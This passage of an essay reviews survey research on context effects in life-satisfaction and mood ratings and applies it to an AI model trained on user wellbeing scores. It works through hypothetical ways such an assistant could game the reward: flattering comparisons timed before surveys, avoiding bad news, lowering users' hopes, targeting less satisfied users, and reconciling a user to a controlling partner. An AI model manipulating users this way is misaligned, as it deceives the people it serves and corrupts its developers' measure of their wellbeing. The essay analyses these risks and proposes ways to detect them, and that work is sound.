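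This result comes from one country during a severe recession, and the effect could differ elsewhere. Fiala (2019), in *Question-order effects of subjective well-being*, registered a larger test across several countries, with 10,520 planned respondents. It varied whether the ladder came at the beginning or end of a survey and whether it followed a sensitive question. The registry lists the study as completed but gives no results.

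### Why Gallup's correction for 2008 was only 0.3

The experiment measured the gap in early 2009. Everyone Gallup interviewed in 2008 had heard political questions, so Gallup also estimated how they would have answered without them. This correction raised the 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans counted as thriving from 45.1% to 48.9%, although answers about the future did not change.

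Gallup had to estimate this from other answers. Working with Deaton, its analysts took people who had not been asked political questions in 2009 and calculated how their ladder ratings were related to their satisfaction with their standard of living. They then used the 2008 answers about living standards to predict what the 2008 ladder ratings would have been without the political questions. However, those questions had also lowered people's satisfaction with their living standards, so a simple prediction comes out too low. Gallup also included the results of the random split in its model, which should have corrected some of this, but its 0.3 is still an estimate for a different year with a changing set of political questions. The gap of about 0.6 is better evidence of how much a preceding question can change ratings, because it compares answers that people actually gave.

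### Choosing the topic for the person

Political questions lowered life ratings by 0.6 on average, but Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that the effect depends on the person. Among people whom Gallup had asked about the direction of the country, only those who disapproved of it gave their own lives lower ratings. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about Obama's performance. The political questions also changed which groups seemed to have better lives, and made the elderly look better off relative to younger people.

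The finding about disapproval needs some care, because researchers can't randomly assign people to dislike the way their country is going, and those who dislike it may have been less satisfied with their lives before the interview. The finding about African Americans is firmer on this point, since Gallup split respondents at random, regardless of race. Both findings fit the weighted-average model, in which mentioning a topic raises or lowers someone's life-satisfaction rating depending on how they feel about it.

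Gallup had to read the same questions to everyone in a group, but an assistant that has talked with someone for months may know how they feel about the president, their job and their sister. It could bring up politics with a user who is delighted by the last election, and ask other users about subjects they enjoy. Training could produce this behavior without the assistant planning it, if ratings were higher after conversations that returned to something the user had spoken of warmly.

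The assistant could also learn to avoid subjects that might lower ratings. Suppose that on the day of a survey, a user wants to talk about losing her job. Helping her think it through might lower her rating that evening, while changing the subject would keep it up but deprive her of a conversation she needed. The Gallup result makes this worrying because the large effect it found was a drop in ratings, and an assistant can prevent a drop by keeping people away from bad news.

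Even a neutral review of their lives might affect people differently. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese people to the best parts of their lives, especially when they had just rated each part separately. Japanese participants tended to give more weight to the worst parts. Reviewing work, family and health before the survey might therefore raise ratings in the United States and lower them in Japan, and an assistant with users in both countries could learn this difference.

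Nobody in these experiments chose a topic to suit each person, so we don't know how much an assistant could gain that way. The gain may depend on who seems to be asking the life question. If the assistant asks it during the same chat, users may leave out what they have just discussed, as people did when Schwarz and colleagues introduced the marriage and life questions together. If the question seems to come from someone else, users have less reason to leave anything out. Schwarz and Strack describe an experiment in which people's happiness and satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.96 when the two questions seemed to come from different researchers, and at 0.75 when they came from the same one. So the assistant's choice of topic might affect the rating more if a developer sent the survey straight after the chat from a separate address than if the assistant asked the question itself.

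## Can a change of attention or comparison raise the rating?

A new comparison can probably raise the rating, and its effect may last much longer than a good mood. The evidence about attention is more mixed. When people think about someone else's life or their own future, they overrate the importance of whatever they focus on, but it is less clear that they do this when they rate their current life.

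### The focusing illusion

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, called this mistake the focusing illusion. Someone who judges a whole life while thinking about one part of it gives that part too much weight, which means w is too high in the weighted average from the last section.

Researchers asked 1,993 students, from two universities in California and two in the Midwest, to rate satisfaction with life overall on a scale from −5 to +5. Some students rated their own lives. Others guessed how satisfied a student with similar values and interests would be at another of the four universities. Californians and Midwesterners rated their own lives almost equally, with a gap of 0.01 after adjusting for demographic differences. But Midwesterners expected a similar student to be 0.57 points more satisfied in California, and Californians expected a gap of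 0.64. Californians were happier with their weather, by about four points in winter, as both groups expected, but both groups overestimated how much this would affect Californians' overall satisfaction.

People make a similar mistake about money. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, asked working women how much of the time people on different incomes spend in a bad mood. The women guessed 58% for people with household incomes below $20,000 and 26% for people with incomes above $100,000. Women with those incomes reported 32% and 20%.

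Kahneman and colleagues also suggest that the life-satisfaction question itself creates a focusing illusion, because it makes people think about how rich they are compared with others. Among 745 women in Ohio, household income correlated at 0.32 with life satisfaction but only 0.06 with happiness averaged over the previous day. A woman can reasonably count financial security in her life's favour even if it doesn't make her day more pleasant, so this difference doesn't show that anyone misjudged her own life.

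Other evidence for the illusion in people's ratings of their own present lives is also weak. Schkade and Kahneman told half of their students that the survey was about climate and wellbeing, but those students didn't give the weather more weight when judging their own lives. Both papers cite the dating experiment, but the large replication of a similar experiment about relationships found no such effect. Gallup's political questions are better evidence that directing people's attention can change these ratings, though they may have worked partly by changing what people thought the life-rating question was about.

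The better-established form of the illusion still matters when a developer chooses its survey questions. OpenAI promised that Sora users would feel their lives were better for using it. Asking users whether they feel that way directs their attention to the product, so they will probably overrate how much difference it has made. The ordinary life-satisfaction question avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the product.

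### What people compare their lives with

A comparison standard is the person, past time or imagined life that someone judges their own life against. Some standards last for decades. Schwarz and Strack describe a study of Americans who were adolescents during the Great Depression. The more they had suffered economically, the more likely they were to report high wellbeing in old age. Perhaps everything afterwards seemed good by comparison, although hardship may have affected them in other ways too.

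A comparison standard can also come from another person in the room. In *The salience of comparison standards and the activation of social norms*, Strack and colleagues found that students reported more happiness when someone worse off was present, especially if the seating drew their attention to that person. In a second experiment, some students gave their answers directly to a person who appeared to be disabled, and the comparison no longer raised their reported happiness. They may have thought it tactless to sound pleased with their own luck. Users who talk privately with a chatbot about someone worse off have no such reason to play down their happiness.

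The published version, *Salience of comparison standards and the activation of social norms*, reports a total of 90 students across the two experiments. The mood experiments whose effects later shrank were about the same size, so the two comparison experiments are a poor guide to how large the effect is.

Lyubomirsky and Ross (1997) cite many laboratory and field studies in which people felt better, or less bad, after comparing themselves with someone worse off than after comparing themselves with someone better off. But they also cite evidence that the direction of the comparison often matters less than its context and how people interpret it. For example, a patient who hears about someone sicker could feel lucky, or could become afraid of getting worse.

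Steffel and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Happy by What Standard?*, tried to set the standard through the wording of the question. They randomly assigned 87 students to one of three questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| How happy are you compared to other people? | 6.37 |
| How happy are you? | 5.68 |
| How happy are you compared to what is typical for you? | 5.19 |

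The gap of 1.18 between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant, but the plain question's average did not differ significantly from either of the others. Someone who is about as happy as usual should answer the last question with a 5, the middle of the scale, however happy they usually are. The experiment therefore shows only that different questions get different answers, not that reminding people of others would change their answer to the plain question.

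The study does give some idea of which standards people use without prompting. Of the 28 students who answered the plain question, 19 said they had compared themselves with their own usual level and eight with other people. Steffel and Oppenheimer point out that comparing oneself with one's usual level could also explain the California result. If students in both regions were judging whether they were happier than usual, their averages could match even if Californians were happier.

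An event can also look better or worse depending on the other events it is compared with. Smith, Diener and Wedell, in *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness*, had people rate how happy they would feel about events within a larger set. The ratings fitted a theory in which an event's rating depends on where it lies between the worst and best in the set and on how many of the others it is better than. It made little difference whether the events had happened to one person or to several. An assistant that reminded someone of many dull weekends could therefore make an ordinary one seem rather good.

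People can also use imagined alternatives as standards. *Winners Love Winning and Losers Love Money* proposes that people start with the most obvious comparison and look for others only if it leaves them unsatisfied. Someone who has just missed a promotion will compare their job with the one they didn't get. An assistant could suggest a more comforting comparison, such as with being unemployed.

### The ladder's own suggestion

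The wording of a wellbeing question may bring a standard of comparison to mind before an assistant says anything. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) reports the ladder experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,581 UK adults each saw one of five versions of the question and described the top and bottom of the scale. With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words people used for the top were about power or money. Removing the ladder image cut this share by 6 percentage points. In a second survey a month later, a version without "top" and "bottom" cut it by about 10 points.

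None of this shows that the ladder raises or lowers people's ratings of their own lives. But it suggests which comparisons would be most useful to an assistant rewarded for ladder answers. For example, telling users that they earn more than most people their age might raise their ladder ratings more than their ratings of how harmonious their life is.

Nilsson and colleagues also asked which step people would like to be on. The average was 8.4 with the ladder and 8.9 without it, and fewer than a third of those who saw the ladder chose 10. The researchers could not explain why. An assistant trained to push every answer towards 10 would aim higher than most people say they want.

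### When the numbers change their meaning

A person can also rate the same life differently because the top or bottom of the scale has come to mean something else. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) illustrates this with a study of Tongans who applied to move to New Zealand, which chose among applicants by lottery. Two to five years later, researchers asked winners and losers to place themselves on a wealth ladder (not the Cantril ladder) running from the poorest people to the richest.

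The migrants generally had higher incomes than the people who had lost the lottery, but they placed themselves no higher on the ladder. They placed their old lives in Tonga 0.75 of a rung below their present ones. The lottery made the two groups similar to begin with, so people who had left Tonga were rating roughly the same life there lower than people who still lived it. The migrants had probably met richer people and so imagined a better life at the top of the ladder.

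Faulty memory could explain some of the gap. Fabian describes a course that did not improve students' study skills. Students who rated their skills at 6 out of 10 afterwards remembered starting at 4, apparently because they assumed the course must have helped. Migrants might likewise assume that moving had improved their lives, although their incomes really had risen.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe such shifts with a formula:

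reported number = (h − k) / d

Here h is how satisfied someone is, measured on the scale as they first understood it. k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since then, and d is the scale's new length divided by its original length. At first k is 0 and d is 1, so someone with an h of 8 reports 8. If the scale stretches by a tenth, d is 1.1 and the same person reports 7.3. If the whole scale moves up by two points instead, k is 2 and they report 6.

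Prati and Senik estimate these shifts by comparing how people rated their lives at the time with how people later rate the same period, allowing for a small average error in memory. In Ukraine, the average ladder rating was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But people in 2023 rated their lives of five years earlier much higher than people had in 2018. Prati and Senik estimate that satisfaction had fallen by about two rungs, and that the ratings didn't show this because people now expected less of even the best possible life. In their survey of about 1,600 Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five years, and 20% said it had fallen.

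Prati and Senik accept that ratings alone can't separate a change in the scale from adaptation, in which people get used to their circumstances and their satisfaction really returns towards its old level. They think both probably happen.

The formula suggests that training on these ratings would give an assistant a worrying incentive to lower users' hopes. Suppose an assistant gradually convinces a user with an h of 5 that the careers and relationships she once hoped for were never realistic. If her scale shrinks by a tenth, she will report 5.6, although she is no more satisfied than before. Suppose another assistant helps a similar user raise her h to 5.5, but also shows her possibilities she had never considered, which stretches her scale by a tenth. She will still report 5, so training would give this assistant no credit for its help.

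### Help or a higher score?

Many of the remarks that change a comparison are things a good friend might say. In a gratitude exercise, people think about what is going well. Fabian gives the example of someone in a Covid lockdown who thinks about being healthy instead of about missing the gym. Fabian treats this as a change of standard that makes people feel better as well as changing the number they report.

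In the earlier example, Ben's assistant reminded him shortly before the survey how much better off he was than at twenty. The same reminder could help him if he had been calling himself a failure after one bad month, because it would correct a mistaken view of his life. Even a comparison with someone worse off can show a person that their problem is common or that others have lived through it. A transcript may not show whether such a remark was useful or only raised the rating because it came just before the survey.

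Developers could test this by randomly stopping the assistant from making such remarks to some users in the week before a survey, while leaving other conversations unchanged. If those users' ratings dropped to the level of people who had never heard the remarks, the remarks had probably been raising only C, the effect of the conditions of asking. If the gain was still there months later, and people also reported better days and acted differently, the remarks had probably helped. Researchers should also check whether the assistant makes more of these remarks as a survey approaches, because users don't need more gratitude that week than in any other.

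Detecting a change in how someone uses the rating scale requires other questions. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked people to rate things that should get the same answer from everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Some people consistently gave higher numbers than others, and about half of the variation in this tendency persisted when the researchers asked again around seven weeks later. A developer could ask such questions before and after months of conversations with the assistant. But an assistant that lowered someone's idea of the best possible life would probably not change how they rate circles. Ratings of invented people's lives would be more relevant, although respondents may fill in missing details from their own lives.

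Asking users to rate their past life satisfaction again, as Prati and Senik do, addresses the problem more directly, but an assistant could influence that answer too. If it often reminded a user how miserable he was last year, he might rate last year lower, and the assistant would then get credit, through the correction, for an improvement that never happened.

### A standard that lasts

A passing mood is fairly easy to classify as an error, but a lasting change in a person's standard becomes part of L, their usual judgement of their life. No neutral standard gives the correct rating, because any judgement of a life depends on some idea of what a good life is.

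Suppose a woman's partner controls her money and keeps her from her friends. Her assistant often mentions women in worse relationships, and she gradually comes to see her own as fairly good. A year later she rates her life 7 instead of 5, has calmer days, and has stopped planning to leave. Judged by her lasting improvement and daily feelings, she looks like someone who has made peace with a permanent injury. But she could escape her situation, and her ratings don't show that difference. A developer would have to look at what the assistant told her, whether it was a fair picture of her situation, and what she gave up after hearing it.

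## How much room do stable ratings leave for manipulation?

Even when life-satisfaction ratings are stable, an assistant could raise the average by as much as some important life changes would. Most people give similar ratings from one survey to the next, which is good evidence that ordinary moods and chance reminders have only modest effects. But the usual measures of stability depend on how people's answers differ from one another, so they barely change when something raises everyone's answer at once.

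### Asking the same people twice

A retest correlation compares the answers the same people give to the same question on two occasions. It is high if the people who gave the highest ratings the first time also gave the highest ratings the second time.

Schwarz and Strack claimed in 1999 that when people answer the same question twice in a one-hour interview, their two answers usually correlate at around 0.40, and never above 0.60. Schimmack, Krause and colleagues reply in *Stability and Change of Well Being* (2009) that this misrepresents the evidence. They cite a meta-analysis of large surveys that found an average correlation of about 0.6 over short intervals, and several studies in which multi-question scales reached more than 0.8 over a month.

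They also collected new data from a German panel survey, which asks the same people about their lives every year. Some panel members answered again six weeks after their annual interview, and so did a separate group who were new to the questions. Fujita and Diener's *Life Satisfaction Set Point* had followed 3,608 people from the same panel for 17 years. The table also includes an interview study by Lucas, Freedman and Cornman and *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, which surveyed 4,999 adults twice.

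| Time between answers | Who answered | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | Participants in a one-hour interview | 0.62 |
| Six weeks | Germans new to the questions | 0.55 |
| Six weeks | Long-standing German panel members | 0.71 |
| About a year | The same panel members | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Six years | Adults answering the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale | 0.66 |
| One to 16 years | Germans followed for 17 years | From 0.63 down to 0.24 |

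The correlations over an hour and over six weeks are similar. People's moods and recent memories should be much more alike an hour apart than six weeks apart, so if these had a large effect on ratings, the correlation over an hour should be much higher. Most of the inconsistency appears within an hour, as we would expect if people simply waver between a 7 and an 8. The comparison is rough because the two correlations come from different groups, and the questions asked during the hour could have changed some answers.

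Lucas and colleagues checked for this by comparing the ratings from the start and end of the interview with ratings the same people had given in earlier years. Both correlated equally well with the older ratings, at about 0.40 to 0.50, so an hour of questions had not made the second rating a worse guide to how people usually saw their lives. Lucas reports that the questions had no major effect on the second rating.

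### Dividing up the differences

Researchers can also estimate how much of the difference between ratings is lasting. They measure the differences by the variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

Life-satisfaction ratings vary partly because some people are always more satisfied than others, partly because people's lives change slowly, and partly because of influences specific to a single occasion. With many years of data, researchers can tell these parts apart by how the correlation between earlier and later ratings falls as the interval grows. Permanent differences raise the correlation equally at any interval, slow changes raise it more over one year than over ten, and influences specific to one occasion don't raise it at all.

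Lucas and Donnellan (2007), in *How stable is happiness?*, applied this method to two national panel studies. They found that 34 to 38% of the variance never changed and another 29 to 34% changed slowly. The remaining variance, about a third, was specific to a single occasion. It includes both C, the effect of the conditions of asking in the earlier formula, and e, the random noise. A single question asked once a year can't separate the two.

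A scale with several questions can separate the effect of mood from random error, because a good mood should raise a person's answers to all the questions on the same day, whereas random error will raise some and lower others. According to Fujita and Diener, when Eid and Diener took repeated measurements over a few weeks, 74% of the variance came from stable differences between people, 16% from the occasion and the rest from random error. Eid and Diener's stable share is larger than Lucas and Donnellan's partly because slow changes look permanent over a few weeks.

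Schimmack and colleagues used their six-week retest to estimate that influences lasting for weeks but not for a year account for about 10% of the variance in life satisfaction. This figure is very uncertain, as their 99% confidence interval implies a range from about 1% to 17%. It also excludes the effects of a single afternoon's mood, which would usually be gone six weeks later and so still count as error.

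Robinson and Klein sensibly reconcile all this with the experiments on earlier questions by arguing that people know a fair amount about their own lives and use that knowledge every time they answer, even if something that has just come to mind also affects the answer.

### What 18% of the variance amounts to

Suppose that day-to-day variation accounts for 18% of the variance in ratings, slightly more than Eid and Diener's figure for the occasion. On a ladder with a standard deviation of 2 rungs, the total variance is 4, so the day-to-day variance is 0.72. Its standard deviation is therefore about 0.85 of a rung, or 42% of the total standard deviation. If the daily variation follows a bell curve, about one day in six will raise a person's rating by 0.85 of a rung or more. If day-to-day variation accounted for 10% of the variance instead, its standard deviation would be 0.63 of a rung.

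This calculation is a strong argument against the most dramatic early experimental results. In the 1983 weather study, people rated their lives 1.7 points higher on sunny days than on rainy ones. If half of all days were sunny, the weather would move ratings 0.85 points above or below the average. That alone would account for the whole 18%, leaving nothing for football results, quarrels, bad sleep or coins found on a photocopier. Minor everyday influences can't all have effects that large, or people's ratings would be much less stable than they are.

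The argument is much weaker against smaller effects. Suppose that a fraction p of people are exposed to something that changes their rating by d rungs, and that the effect is the same for all of them. The share of the variance it explains is:

share = p(1 − p)d² / SD²

Here are the results for some effects from earlier sections, treating them all as rungs on a ladder with a standard deviation (SD) of 2:

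| Influence | Change in rating | People exposed | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine rather than rain, as in 1983 | 1.7 | Half | 18% |
| Political questions before the ladder, as in 2009 | 0.6 | Half | 2% |
| Good rather than bad mood, in the replications | 0.3 | Half | 0.6% |
| Unemployment, by Deaton's comparison | 0.8 | One in 20 | 0.8% |

Gallup's political questions had a very large effect on the average rating, yet an effect of that size explains only about 2% of the variance. Unemployment explains less than 1%, though losing a job clearly matters. A factor can therefore explain little of the variance and still change the average enough for any government to notice.

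If everyone is exposed, p is 1 and the share is zero. An assistant that raised every user's rating by 0.6 of a rung would add nothing to the variance, so even a perfect division of the variance would not reveal it.

### Unplanned and planned influences

The German panel members answered after whatever kind of day they'd had, and none had just talked with an assistant trained to raise their ratings. Their answers therefore show how much ratings vary when nobody is trying to change them. Even if ratings are stable under those conditions, an assistant trained to raise them could still push them up.

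An assistant could raise the average rating without creating unusual conditions if it could make survey days more like the better days users already have. How much of the normal range it could control is unknown. Some of the variation comes from illness, money or other people, which a conversation can't easily change, and the mood replications suggest that cheering someone up just before the question raises the rating only a little.

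Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, explain that averaging a person's answers over many occasions reduces the influence of moods and situations. This works well when those influences are unrelated from one occasion to the next. Averaging 12 ratings, for example, would reduce a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.85 to about 0.25. But if an assistant added 0.3 of a rung before each survey, the average would still be 0.3 too high. More data would also reduce the noise that hides this push, making it easier for training to find.

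### When a bias makes ratings look more reliable

Retest correlations, like the variance, don't detect a shift that is the same for everyone. Suppose three users rate their lives 4, 6 and 8 in January, and an assistant then finds a way to raise every user's rating by a point before each later survey. In June they answer 5, 7 and 9. The retest correlation is a perfect 1, because the users are still in the same order and the same distance apart.

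The retest correlation can even rise if the assistant influences some users more than others. Suppose that lasting differences between people have a variance of 2.4 and random noise has a variance of 1.6. The retest correlation is the lasting variance divided by the total, 2.4 out of 4, or 0.60. Now suppose the assistant raises some users' ratings a lot and others' only slightly, with each user's increase the same in every survey, and that this adds 0.4 to the lasting variance. The correlation becomes 2.8 out of 4.4, or 0.64, and a developer who judged the survey by its retest correlation would think the survey had improved.

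Survey researchers already face this problem without any deliberate manipulation. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* argues that Schwarz and Strack were wrong to blame unstable influences such as mood, because these can't explain why ratings are so stable, but that a stable bias could. One candidate is halo bias, a tendency to rate everything favourably, which would keep someone's ratings high year after year however their life was going. The essay concludes that halo bias might account for a substantial part of the reliable variance. A high retest correlation can't rule this out, and Schimmack and colleagues list systematic error as a major limitation of their study.

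An assistant that talks to someone every day could become another stable source of bias. A user who hears the same flattering comparison before each survey would give consistent answers, and so would a user whose life had really improved.

### Whose ratings vary most

People differ a great deal in how steady their ratings are. Fujita and Diener calculated the standard deviation of each person's 17 annual answers. The average was 1.28 points on the 0 to 10 scale, but the steadiest quarter of people were below 0.90 and the least steady quarter were above 1.59. One person in their data moved between 6 and 8 for most of the period, while another gave a 4 one year and a 9 the next.

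People whose ratings varied more tended to have lower average satisfaction (a correlation of −0.47). This could be partly because people near the top of the scale have little room to move up. But a weaker correlation of −0.26 remained among the 175 people whose average was below the middle of the scale.

These ratings were given yearly, so their variation includes real changes in people's lives, such as repeated job losses, as well as random noise. It doesn't show who is easiest to influence on a given day. Still, if variable ratings are even partly a sign of sensitivity to the circumstances in which people are asked, an assistant would gain most by manipulating its less satisfied users, who also have more room to move up before they reach 10. Training might then concentrate the manipulation on the people who most need real help.

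### How fast lives change

Ratings are stable over months but can change over years. Fujita and Diener compared each person's average for the first five years with their average for the last five and found a correlation of only 0.51. About 24% of people had changed significantly, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Three times as many had gone down as up, and almost 9% had moved by 3 points or more. Lysberg, Bertelsen and colleagues (2020, *Change and stability*) followed more than 14,500 people in Norway who were in their twenties and thirties at the start, and only about 20% kept a stable level over 20 years.

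These long-term changes seem to have real causes. In *Marriage Matters*, Schimmack and Lucas (2007) name divorce, unemployment and disability as events with lasting effects on life satisfaction. They also correct Fujita and Diener's correlations for random error and get a stability of 0.94 over one year but only 0.42 over 16 years. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on these ratings, because an assistant that really improved people's lives could raise them.

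The difficulty is that the stable part of life satisfaction changes slowly. Schimmack and colleagues estimate that it correlates with itself at 0.89 over a year and 0.99 over six weeks. On a ladder with a standard deviation of 2, it would typically move by about half a rung in a year, but by less than a fifth of a rung in six weeks. The day-to-day part in the example above has a standard deviation of 0.85, which is several times larger than the six-week change.

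If a developer surveys users a few weeks after a conversation, most of the change in any one person's rating will be temporary, although random changes mostly cancel out in a large group. Natural variation doesn't limit how much real help can do. An assistant that got someone out of debt in six weeks might do far more for them than six ordinary weeks would, but that kind of help is much harder to give than a cheerful chat.

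### Comparing the push with real events

Ratings in the Australian survey discussed earlier had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If 18% of the variance is day to day, that day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of 0.64 points. An assistant that shifted everyone up by a third of this, which is like replacing a user's average day with one better than 63% of their days, would raise the average rating by 0.21 points. That is about the same as the effect the survey found for having a job.

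By contrast, if one user in 20 is unemployed and an assistant finds jobs for all of them, the average across all users will rise by just 0.01, or by 0.04 on Deaton's estimate. Pushing every user's rating up by 0.04 would earn at least as much reward.

Stability does make very large pushes easier to notice. In the six-year study, the average score on the Satisfaction With Life Scale was 27.0 both times, and the jump in Gallup's average in April 2009 stood out because national averages normally move so little. If users' average rating rose by half a rung in the week after a model update, the developer should suspect the conditions under which users were asked, since hardly anything improves so many lives so quickly. A rise of 0.04, or a larger one spread over a year, would be much harder to tell from the improvement the developer hoped for.

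How much protection stability gives also depends on how the ratings are used. A charity can still use them to find people who are struggling if an assistant has raised everyone's answer by 0.3, because the least satisfied people will still give the lowest ratings. But if one kind of conversation adds 0.3 by changing the conditions in which users are asked, training will favour that kind of conversation, however stable the differences between users are.

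## Are reports of feelings easier to manipulate than judgements of life?

A single report of how someone feels right now is easier to raise than a judgement of their whole life, but raising it usually means the person does feel better for a few minutes. Reports of feelings at many random moments are much harder to raise without making someone's days more pleasant. But using them as a reward can penalise an assistant for helping someone through something difficult and worthwhile.

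### When a good mood is the right answer

A passing good mood, like Ben's after his pleasant evening, adds error to a life evaluation, but a momentary rating should record it. But question order can distort reports of feelings too. In a British experiment that the National Academies describe, people rated themselves less relaxed, calm, excited and energised when the questions about negative feelings came first, and reported more worry and boredom when the positive questions came first. An assistant that asked about some feelings just before a survey might have a similar effect.

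The bigger problem with a single momentary rating is that it covers so little time. Suppose a joke raises someone's mood by one point for ten minutes, and the question arrives in that time. The rating goes up by one point, but the person's average mood over 16 waking hours goes up by only about 0.01 points. The rating is accurate for that moment, but training would reward the joke as if it had improved the whole day.

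In *The Association Between Life Satisfaction and Affective Well-Being*, Berlin and Fors (2017) texted 252 Swedes at 27 random times over seven weeks, asking them to rate how they felt at that moment from 0 to 10. Some of the messages also asked about life satisfaction. People's mood ratings three weeks apart correlated at 0.30, compared with 0.72 for their life-satisfaction ratings.

From the covariances they report, we calculate that when someone's mood rating was one point above its usual level, their life-satisfaction rating was about 0.35 points above its usual level. This is a stronger link than the mood experiments found, perhaps because an event such as a quarrel can affect both someone's mood and their view of their life. Even with this stronger link, an assistant that cheered someone up enough to raise their mood rating by one point would raise their life-satisfaction rating by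 only about a third of a point.

### What happened to Gallup's emotion questions

Gallup randomly chose some people to answer political questions before the ladder question, which lowered their ladder ratings by about 0.6 of a rung. Later in the same interview, Gallup asked people whether they had experienced a lot of various emotions the day before. Deaton found no significant difference in smiling, enjoyment or happiness between people who had heard the political questions and people who hadn't. The share reporting stress was 1.7 percentage points higher among those who had heard them, and the shares reporting anger and worry were each 0.6 points higher, though the result for worry was barely significant.

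These effects are small. On a ladder with a standard deviation of 2, a drop of 0.6 is 0.3 standard deviations. The rise in stress was about 0.04 standard deviations, if between a fifth and four fifths of people reported stress.

However, the emotion questions came much later than the ladder, so the effect of the political questions may have worn off. The National Academies point out that the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions' position from the effect of their type. Satisfaction with living standards, which Gallup asked about in between, fell by about twice as much as stress rose. This could mean that judgements are easier to shift than reports of feelings, or only that this question was closer to the political ones. Gallup could have found out by asking some people about their emotions right after the political questions.

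The emotion questions were also about the day before the call. Hearing about the president can't change how someone felt yesterday, only how they remember it or what they choose to report. A question about how they felt right now might have been much more sensitive. The Gallup result is therefore some evidence that answers about yesterday are hard to influence this way, but it doesn't show the same for ratings of current feelings.

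### Memories of a day

"Yesterday" questions rely on memory, so they could share the bias towards extreme moments and endings seen in the cold-water experiment. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested for this bias in 682 patients having a camera examination of the bowel. For a random half, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in place for up to three minutes before removing it, so that the procedure ended less painfully. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 for these patients and 2.5 for the others. Average and peak pain did not differ significantly between the groups, but patients with the gentler ending later rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others.

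That is a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation from changing only the end. But the patients' memories were still fairly accurate. Their ratings correlated more strongly with average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33).

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found that people's feelings at the peak and end of an experience predicted their later ratings of it about as well as their average feeling did, across 174 results from many kinds of experience. This doesn't prove that people ignore the average, because an experience with a terrible peak usually has a bad average too.

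Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, allowed for this. They had 1,889 people report their feelings several times a day for four weeks and then look back. Peaks and ends still influenced the retrospective ratings more than they should have, and how much depended on the wording of the question. The best, worst and last weeks mattered more than single moments, so one pleasant goodbye probably wouldn't change a rating of the whole month much.

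Lifting someone's mood at the end of a day may not change their rating of that day much. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013), people will almost certainly rate a day higher if it ends well, even when their average feeling over the day is the same. But Neubauer (2020), in *How was your day?*, found that end-of-day ratings agreed fairly well with the average of ratings made during the day, with only small biases towards the worst and most recent bad feelings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which people largely ignored how the day ended. An assistant that chatted with users just before bed could probably raise their ratings of the day a little, but much less than their ratings of that moment.

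A better memory can do some good. Redelmeier and colleagues found that patients with the gentler ending had 41% higher odds of returning for another examination, although this was significant only after adjusting for medical history and test results. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts that such examinations protect people's health, but argues that doctors fail to respect patients' autonomy if they prolong the examinations without telling them. A chatbot's warm goodbye doesn't prolong anyone's pain, but it may only bring people back to the chatbot, which isn't obviously good for them.

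### Reconstructing a day or sampling it

Day reconstruction, in which people describe a day episode by episode in a diary, reduces these memory errors. The National Research Council describes a study in which 120 older adults reported their feelings six times a day for four days. They also reconstructed one of the days and rated all four overall. Average happiness was 2.8 in the reports made during the day, 2.7 in the reconstruction and 3.0 in the overall rating. For physical activity, the reconstruction (1.6) was close to the reports made during the day (1.8), but the overall rating (2.7) was much too high.

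To raise a rating based on a reconstruction of the day, an assistant would have to improve many of the day's episodes, or the user's memories of them. It could try to improve the memories by calling a dull lunch "a nice break" in a chat before the user fills in the diary. A full reconstruction can take up to an hour, so few users would do it often.

Sampling feelings at random moments hardly relies on memory. The joke that raised someone's mood for ten minutes would have only about a one in 96 chance of overlapping with a question, so its expected effect on the rating would be 0.01, the same as its effect on the day. One momentary rating is a poor guide to how someone usually feels, but the average of 27 ratings, as in the Swedish study, should have a retest correlation of about 0.9.

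Random sampling still leaves two ways to raise the average without improving people's days much. The National Research Council warns that people may skip a prompt during a very good or very bad moment, such as a row with a spouse. If an assistant's users answered less often when they were miserable, their average would rise even if they felt no better. The assistant could also keep them talking. If chatting raises someone's mood by half a point, two more hours of it a day will raise their average by 0.06. The gain in pleasant feelings is real, but they may lose time for sleep or friends, and the harm from that may appear only later.

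### Whether feelings and judgements agree

If people who usually feel good also judge their lives to be good, it might not matter much which answer a developer rewards. In the Swedish study, mood and life satisfaction correlated at 0.65 when people rated both at the same time, but at 0.42 when the ratings were three weeks apart. Berlin and Fors attribute the difference mostly to passing moods affecting both answers. They then corrected the lower figure for the unreliability of the two ratings:

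corrected correlation = 0.42 / √(0.72 × 0.30) ≈ 0.9

Berlin and Fors found a corrected correlation of 0.78 between people's usual feelings and their usual judgement of their life when they used the five-question Satisfaction With Life Scale. Earlier studies without such corrections typically found 0.3 to 0.6. Only 8.4% of the people Berlin and Fors invited took part, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, but the two kinds of answer are probably more closely related than the uncorrected correlations suggest.

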